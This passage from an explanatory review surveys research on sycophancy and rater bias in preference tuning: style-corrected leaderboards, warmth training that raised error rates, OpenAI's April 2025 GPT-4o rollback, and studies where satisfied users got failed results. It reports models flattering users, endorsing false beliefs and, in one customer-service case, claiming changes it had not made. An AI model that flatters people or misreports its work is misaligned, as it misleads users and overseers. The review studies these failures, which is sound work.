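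Citations can have a similar effect, as with the broken web links that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2025) collected votes on answers from assistants that search the web. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. It makes sense to value citations because they help readers who open them, but a voter who only counts them rewards an answer for looking well researched.

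### Correcting a leaderboard for style

If voters favour long and heavily formatted answers, a developer can climb a public leaderboard by training a model to write them. Arena normally ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single strength. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 post by the site's operators, added the style of the two answers to the formula. In simplified form:

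P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁ × L + γ₂ × F)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, L is the difference in length between their answers, and F is the difference in formatting. The actual version has separate terms for headings, lists and bold text. The regression estimates the γ weights and the strengths together from all the votes. It can separate them because answer lengths vary even across comparisons of the same two models. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

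For example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers are always twice as long as B's. Suppose also that, across all votes, doubling an answer's length multiplies its odds of winning by 1.3. A's corrected odds are then 1.5 divided by 1.3, or about 1.15, so the formula predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

When Arena first corrected its rankings for response length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect on raters' votes than any kind of formatting. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

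There is a similar correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) uses a regression to estimate how often each model would win if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct for style, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4 had favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did.

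The main objection to these corrections is that they also remove credit for real help. One answer may be longer than another because it includes a step that the reader needs, and a numbered list may make a repair easier to follow. The regression shows that longer answers win more often, but not why. A correction for complex language would have the same problem, since Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in complex answers.

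The ordinary ranking estimates which model people prefer, and the corrected one estimates which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and layout. Someone choosing an assistant may reasonably care more about the ordinary ranking, because they will be reading the model's answers in its usual style. The corrected ranking is more useful to someone who suspects a model gained votes by padding its answers.

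Neither ranking measures correctness. The correction covers only the traits in the formula, so a model can still gain votes by sounding certain or agreeing with the visitor. Correcting for more traits would increase the risk of removing something useful.

### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

All of this assumes that raters have preferences for a model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often may not. Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Checking whether each rater is consistent can't reveal these differences, because all three can apply their own definition perfectly.

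The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to ratings in general.

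In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 under one wording and 0 under another.

Random inconsistency would mostly average out across many raters, but the less consistent raters also tended to see less harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed those with high inconsistency, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore affect the result considerably, though the more consistent raters weren't necessarily right. A person who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern.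 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Their argument is strongest for questions of value, such as harm or political neutrality, and weaker for factual questions. It still matters for facts that raters can't judge, because a rater choosing between two unfamiliar claims may choose by tone or length.

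### When raters do track accuracy

Raters should judge accuracy better if they know the subject, have enough time, can consult sources, or can test the answer. The evidence for each condition is mostly indirect, because few studies vary one while keeping the others fixed.

Expertise helps raters judge accuracy, but it isn't enough. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers generally preferred human answers to ChatGPT's, about half of which were wrong, but they still missed a large share of the errors. Wang and colleagues thought expertise mattered enough that they removed code from their data rather than ask non-programmers about it.

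Raters need time to check facts, and they agree less on judgments that require it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed at 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and at 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of checking facts. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an argument about a long passage, and the evaluators were worse at spotting wrong answers after the model had been trained with RLHF.

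Raters who have sources can catch some errors without any special knowledge. InstructGPT's raters could find invented information in a summary by comparing it with the original text. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had no sources and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This is consistent with sources helping, but the study had no comparison group with internet access.

A rater can test an answer instead of relying on an impression of it, for example by running code. The test's value depends on what it covers, since Wen and colleagues found that a wrong program can pass a few simple tests.

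Learning afterwards whether an answer was right can also improve people's judgement. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants played 50 rounds of a quiz about obscure capital cities, deciding each time whether to rely on an AI's answer. After each round they found out whether they had made the correct decision. When the AI sounded confident only if it was right, they decided correctly 97% of the time, although they were unlikely to know the capitals themselves. When it gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20, they decided correctly 76% of the time in the misleading rounds and only 86% in the others. A rater who compares two answers for a preference dataset usually gets no such feedback.

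## Whether a more pleasing manner costs accuracy

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training can change a model's style without changing its knowledge. If so, a developer should be able to make an assistant friendlier without making its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, April 2026) tested this by making five assistants warmer and counting their mistakes.

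### Five assistants retrained to sound warmer

The researchers took 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations people had with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. They defined warmth as how much a reply leads the user to infer good intentions. In practice this meant more empathy, informal language, validation and use of "we". They told GPT-4o to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

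They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. All five had already been trained as assistants. They compared each original model with its version after two passes through the data, when an automatic warmth score had stopped rising quickly. People also rated the retrained models' answers as warmer.

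The test questions came from four sets. TriviaQA covers general facts, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. Disinfo has 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements. The full analysis covers 439,792 observations.

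The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the average relative increase was 60%.

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions, since all four task averages are below 10. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports this as "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase rather than a difference in percentage points. For example, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 17% is 7 percentage points but 70% more mistakes.

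### Sadness and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. These expressed an emotion, concerned the user's relationship with the model, or stated how much depended on the answer. In half the conditions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
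|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The increase for sadness is large, though, while anger and happiness had no significant effect of their own. False beliefs also raised the original models' error rates, but warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse those beliefs.

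The press release gives two examples. When a user suggested that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model said that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replied, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and said that declassified documents supported the idea. When another user asked whether the Moon landings were real, the warm model said that opinions differed. This user had expressed no view for the model to agree with, so warmth training seems to have made the model reluctant to contradict anybody.

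One possible explanation is that the first words of an answer, where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between tuned and base models, influence the rest. A model that opens by treating a false claim as intriguing is less likely to then flatly deny it. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain how a change of tone could change the facts in an answer without changing what the model had learned.

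### What the models could still do

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They seemed to have kept most of the knowledge they stored and could reach, even though what they told people had become less accurate.

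This supports the claim, in the dispute over superficial alignment, that light fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. But it contradicts the assumption that a developer can therefore adjust style without affecting substance, at least if "substance" means the answers people get.

The evidence that the warm model kept its knowledge is incomplete, because MMLU and GSM8K use different questions from the four main tests and a more rigid format. A stricter experiment would give the model the same questions both as multiple-choice items and as messages from a user. If it chose the right option but gave the wrong answer in conversation, that would show it still had the knowledge.

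Shorter answers explain very little of the loss of accuracy. The warm models wrote 734 characters on average and the originals 877, but the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher after adjusting for length.

### Was it warmth or just fine-tuning?

Any further training can damage a finished assistant, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

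The control is convincing for the larger Llama and for Qwen, whose warm and cold versions were trained identically except for the style of the replies. It is weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version to keep training stable. They didn't train cold versions of the two smaller models.

In the October 2026 preprint *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning data is mostly to blame. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of three versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, another used warm rewrites, and an "adaptive" version matched the tone to the request, giving warm replies only to emotional or personal messages. The table averages the results over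 the three models. CounselBench measures the empathy of replies to mental-health questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other scores are percentages.

| | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| GSM8K | 68 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| CounselBench | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

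Training on the original replies lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. So for small models, a drop in accuracy after warmth training does not by itself show that warmth caused it. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between long conversations with ChatGPT and the short factual or mathematical questions in the tests.

The preprint doesn't refute the Nature study, because the two experiments differ in several important ways. Shi and colleagues used a higher learning rate and about five times as much training data, counting repeated passes. Their models were all about the size of the one that had lost general knowledge in the earlier study, whose cold control used much larger models. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, the kind of test on which Ibrahim and colleagues had found little change. On their sycophancy test, the models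 agreed with the user more than 93% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic.

A second experiment in the preprint partly supports the view that the preprint criticises. The researchers assembled 4,803 requests resembling those in their tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once warmly and once in a tone suited to the subject. Models trained on either set of answers mostly kept their scores on mathematics and factual questions, perhaps partly because many of the requests came from the training sets of the same tests. But the two groups differed on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The always-warm models scored 27%, 22% and 55% for honesty, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for the models with a varied tone. All the models were trained on the same requests, so a mismatch between training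 and test data can't easily explain that difference.

Shi and colleagues also put sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences around the test questions. The always-warm models' accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point on TruthfulQA and 5 on TriviaQA, about as much as the original models' did. Shi and colleagues didn't reproduce the larger losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found when users expressed emotion. But the warm models were only slightly more empathetic than the original models on CounselBench, so this was a mild test of whether warmth reduces accuracy.

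### Some warmth at little cost

A developer can also ask for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did, although Qwen's accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on two models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the warm prompt from the Nature study raised the empathy score from 3.5 to 4.7, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 74% to 58% and the MedQA score from 55% to 43%. With a prompt to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, empathy rose only to 3.8, but TruthfulQA rose to 80% and MedQA to 59%.

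GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, lost less accuracy when prompted to be warmer. A prompt that told it to make emotional connection its highest priority raised its empathy score from 3.7 to 4.7, while its scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA each fell by only about 1 percentage point and its mathematics score fell by about 5. The loss of accuracy thus varied a great deal with the model and the wording of the prompt, which makes a fixed trade-off between warmth and accuracy unlikely.

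Warmth is also difficult to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked it during training with an automatic score that compares how likely a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual replies, then used the ratings to rank pairs of replies to the same question. The automatic score matched these rankings only 31% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for six other automatic judges. Warmth and empathy aren't identical, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had human ratings, so their models probably were warmer. But two studies that report "more warmth" may have changed different things.

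### From imitation to reward

The Nature study used SFT on warm answers, without a reward model or human preferences. It shows that training a model to imitate a friendlier style can make its answers less accurate, but not whether RLHF has the same effect or how large that effect would be. Raters who prefer friendly answers often prefer correct ones too, so preference tuning may also raise accuracy, as it did for the largest InstructGPT model on TruthfulQA.

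A model trained on human preferences may likewise link traits that nobody meant to connect. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that if friendly answers in the training data also tend to agree with the user, rewarding friendliness will reward agreement.

The experiment closest to RLHF is a run by Shi and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with another model scoring its answers mainly for empathy. The reward also included a rating for accuracy, but the scoring model had no answer key. After training, the Qwen model's CounselBench score rose from 3.6 to 3.9, while TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK from 26% to 20%. Its scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA didn't change, and MedQA rose slightly. One run on one small model is weak evidence, though the pattern resembles the one in the Nature study.

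### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger, uncontrolled test took place in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to improve its default personality. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI admitted that the new version was "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

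OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

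A small change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. The main signal scores honest criticism one point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery one point above criticism. Criticism leads by 0.1 points if the main signal has 55% of the weight, but flattery leads by the same amount if it has 45%. InstructGPT's training multiplied the penalty on drift by 0.02. With that multiplier and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the formula for ideal RLHF turns a lead of 0.1 points into odds of e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148 to 1, so the model would give the leading reply more than 99% of the time.

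Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Users seemed to like the model, and results on the company's own test sets also generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

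By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer a choice of default personalities.

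This is better evidence about training on approval than the Nature study, because users' reactions were part of the reward, but it is weaker evidence about cause, since several changes happened together and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The posts also report no change in factual accuracy. They describe a loss of sound judgement, the other part of sycophancy, which is harder to check against an answer key.

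### What people missed in GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many users criticised GPT-5 as too "cold" compared with the older model, and that OpenAI made it friendlier after the backlash. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

The reaction supports Lambert's claim that personality is part of what people value in an assistant, since users missed the manner they were used to even when they had a newer model. It doesn't show that they wanted sycophancy, at least in its most extreme form, because OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, after only a few days. The complaints also don't show what most users thought, since people content with GPT-5 had little reason to say so.

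They do show why a developer can't simply choose the cold models from the Nature study. An assistant that is slightly more accurate but unpleasant to use may help fewer people, and commercial pressure also favors assistants that people like.

### What developers have measured since

Developers now test for sycophancy directly, although the published figures mostly come from their own tests. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in automated audits. In a harder test, the models took over older conversations partway through. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy.

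In 2026 Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted advice about their own lives. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Anthropic said that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and is given only one side of the story.

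Anthropic then wrote synthetic training examples that put Claude in this position. Opus 4.7, which was trained on them, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other kinds of guidance. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably with suitable data. The lower rate doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 stayed as warm. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how assistants talk, recommends that tests of persona changes also measure factual accuracy and agreement with false beliefs. Such tests would have caught the problem in the Nature study.

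### An inherent conflict or a learned one

Ibrahim and colleagues made a general claim in the title of their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but in the title of the Nature version they wrote only that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy. They still think the trade-off is real because it appeared in five models and with both fine-tuning and prompts, and because people also soften hard truths to protect a relationship. But they don't claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy.

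The researchers suggest two causes, both in the data. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. If a model has learned that friendly speakers rarely contradict people, training it to be friendly will also make it contradict people less. Different data could then weaken that link. The rewrites may have contributed too. The model that produced them was told to validate the user and could have softened some corrections, and the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals.

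Studies of models' internal activity suggest that warmth and sycophancy are linked but not identical. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. They found a direction for each trait by taking the model's average internal activity on examples that showed the trait and subtracting the average on examples that didn't. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activity while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. The table gives their scores as percentages, where higher means more of the trait.

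| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Do both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Do both, with the directions separated | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

Subtracting sycophancy from the model also removed more than half of its warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues reduced this side effect by changing the coordinates so that moving along one trait's direction did not change the other trait's coordinate, but warmth was still almost 20 points below where it started. They think the two traits are partly intrinsically linked. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but the model was already so sycophantic that an increase would have been hard to detect.

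Experiments in the 2025 paper *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* changed how often a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed with users who were wrong, while hardly affecting how often it agreed with users who were right. An assistant can therefore stop endorsing mistakes without becoming generally disagreeable.

The evidence suggests that much of the trade-off is learned. Its size varied widely with the model and the prompt, cold and warm versions of the same conversations had different effects, and targeted examples halved one model's sycophancy rate. But most of the successful methods avoid the conflict instead of resolving it. Shi and colleagues' varied-tone data, for example, used a firm tone for requests that invited sycophancy and reserved warmth for emotional support, so it didn't teach a model to correct somebody warmly.

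A better test would train one model on warm replies that correct users' mistakes and another on equally warm replies to users who had made none. People would then confirm that both models sounded as warm as the ones in the Nature study. If the first model kept its accuracy when a sad user stated a false belief, the training data would be the main cause of the lost accuracy in that study. A reply to a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat can offer sympathy and still say that the Earth is round. Warmth and accuracy would still conflict for users who take any correction as coldness, because no wording can both agree with them and give the right answer.

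## Whether satisfied users got what they needed

A correct answer helps only if the person who asked can use it. Bean and colleagues found that language models did well on medical questions by themselves, but people who used the models to answer such questions did not. Something can go wrong when users choose which symptoms to describe, look for the important part of the reply or decide what to do.

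Developers rarely see what happens to users after a conversation, so they rely on signs of satisfaction such as ratings and thumbs-up clicks. This is reasonable if people who like an answer are usually better off for it. A few studies have tested this by recording both what people thought of an assistant and the results of using it.

### Customer service that felt good and failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, tested customer-service assistants on tasks such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. A language model played the customer. Afterwards, a mostly automatic check determined whether the assistant had made the right changes in the company's database.

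Three people then read 150 of these conversations and rated how satisfying each one was, from 1 to 7. They saw the messages but not the assistant's actions in the database, and nobody told them whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate the feeling of being served, and warned that an assistant can feel great without solving the problem.

The panel gave 40 conversations a score of at least 5, and the assistant had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). It had failed in 86 of all 150 conversations (57.3%), so customers in the highly rated conversations were about as likely to get what they asked for as customers overall. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, not significantly different from zero. Ratings of how helpful the assistant seemed didn't predict success any better, with a correlation of −0.129. The three raters mostly agreed with one another, so careless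 rating doesn't explain the result.

In one conversation, a customer asked to change all of his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple shirt. The assistant said it had made both changes, the customer left satisfied, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. However, one of the orders had not changed. The messages didn't show this, but a real customer would have found out when the wrong shirt arrived.

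The customers were simulated, and the raters were onlookers with no stake in the outcome. All the conversations came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had deliberately impaired some versions of it. One version had to stop after six steps, too few to complete any task. Its conversations still averaged 4.64, the second-highest score among the twelve versions, because each message seemed helpful by itself. The sample included only 40 highly rated conversations, so the true failure rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, and a modest link between satisfaction and success remains possible.

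A rater who can see the assistant's actions can be better at spotting failures. For a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues showed a language model the customer's goal and the database actions and had it judge each conversation. The assistant had failed in 20% of the conversations this judge approved, compared with 40.2% overall. When a language model played an ordinary shopper and saw only the messages, the failure rate among the conversations it liked was 32.7%.

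The paper also examined 50 mathematics tutoring conversations from an existing dataset. Of the 31 that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) were incorrect. In one, which was rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165 instead of 330. People can therefore be very satisfied with wrong tutoring, but the paper doesn't give the share of all 50 conversations that were incorrect. If that share was well above 38.7%, high ratings were still a useful sign of correctness.

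### Single conversations and whole systems

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), a study of voice assistants, seems to contradict the Amazon result. In the study, 776 people each talked to one of seven assistants for up to ten minutes and then rated it from 1 to 6. In about 40% of the conversations, the person had a practical task, such as booking a flight or managing a calendar, in a simulated environment, and software recorded how many of the required steps the assistant completed. The table gives the averages for those tasks.

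| | Steps completed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.87, but with only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. There are also exceptions, such as people preferring Qwen3-Omni to GPT-4o mini audio even though Qwen3-Omni completed far fewer steps. Even so, the relationship is much stronger than any in the Amazon panel's ratings.

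The 0.87 was calculated from the averages of whole systems and the −0.147 from single conversations, which partly explains the difference. Averaging removes much of the variation that comes from an easy task, a generous rater or a lucky guess. In the voice study, ratings of how natural an assistant sounded and how effective it seemed had a correlation of 0.53 across single conversations and 0.95 across the seven systems' averages.

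The published averages and standard errors also allow a rough calculation of how weak the relationship could be in single conversations. Suppose that satisfaction had nothing to do with progress among the conversations with any one assistant. The correlation across all the conversations would then be:

r(conversations) = r(systems) × √(b₁ × b₂)

Here b₁ is the share of the variation in satisfaction that comes from differences between the systems, and b₂ is the same share for task progress. They are about 21% and 11%, which gives 0.87 × √(0.21 × 0.11), or about 0.13. Satisfaction and task progress can therefore have a correlation of 0.87 across systems but almost none across single conversations. Gan and colleagues don't report the correlation for single conversations, which may well be higher than 0.13.

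In the Amazon paper, when one conversation succeeded and another failed, the simulated shopper favoured the successful one in its ratings about 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. But when averaged for each of 25 assistants from six companies, those ratings have a correlation of about 0.77 with the assistants' success rates. The human panel's average ratings for the twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a correlation of about 0.5 with success. Twelve versions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the correlation would be about 0.8 without the version that stopped after six steps.

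So the two studies can both be right. Average satisfaction can help someone choose between two assistants, but it is less reliable when their success rates are close. The simulated shopper preferred the worse assistant in about 10% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, and in 30% of closer pairs. A person's satisfaction with one conversation is much weaker evidence that the conversation achieved anything.

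Preference tuning relies on the weaker kind of evidence, because a reward model learns from comparisons of single answers, often from the same model.

The studies differ in more than the level of comparison. The people in the voice study held the conversations themselves, and a panel on their screen showed which steps the assistant had completed. They also earned an extra dollar if the task succeeded. They therefore had a way to base their ratings on the result and a reason to do so, while the Amazon raters had neither. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by hiding the panel from half the participants and comparing ratings with results in every conversation.

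### Programmers and the code they liked

Programmers can usually test what an assistant gives them, so their satisfaction should depend more on whether it works. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied about 15,000 people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. After finishing a piece of work, the agent invited the user to rate it from one to five stars.

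The researchers compared these ratings with two actions recorded by Git, which programmers use to track changes. A "commit" saves a set of changes, and a "push" uploads them to a shared copy of the project. Higher ratings went with more commits and more pushes, but the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.12. Neither action measures benefit very well, since people sometimes upload faulty code, and somebody who only wanted an explanation has nothing to upload. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't.

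The same study also compared two whole systems by randomly assigning conversations to either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, both released in 2025. GPT-5 did better on six of seven programming and office-work benchmarks, but its users were about 8% less satisfied. They also pushed code 16% less often and sent fewer messages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that users gave up earlier. Here, satisfaction may have been a better guide than the benchmarks to how much work people got done, although a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a general rule.

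Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, measured performance directly. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without assistance, and the rest used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete if the code passed hidden tests.

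Models that scored higher on benchmarks made the programmers more productive, mainly by reducing the time they spent on each task, though a large benchmark gain didn't always raise productivity by much. To measure preference, Mozannar and colleagues counted how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. These counts correlated with how helpful the programmers found the model, but not reliably with how well the programmers performed.

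That result is a warning for companies that measure success by accepted suggestions, because a suggestion accepted with one keystroke may take ten minutes to fix. It is weaker evidence about considered preferences, since a programmer may accept code they think is mediocre as a starting point. The study used GPT-4o and older models, so it also can't show how much today's much stronger coding assistants help.

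### Advice that people preferred

A customer who gets the wrong shirt eventually notices, but someone who gets bad personal advice may not, because the advice can change how they judge their own situation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). An assistant that tells a user "you did what's right for you" may have endorsed a bad decision without agreeing with any false statement.

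They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

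The paper summarises this as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be in percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit community's rate of zero. Some of the difference on general advice may be harmless, because many of those plans presumably deserved approval.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds. The table shows how many points the sycophantic advice moved their answers on a seven-point scale.

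| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
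| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

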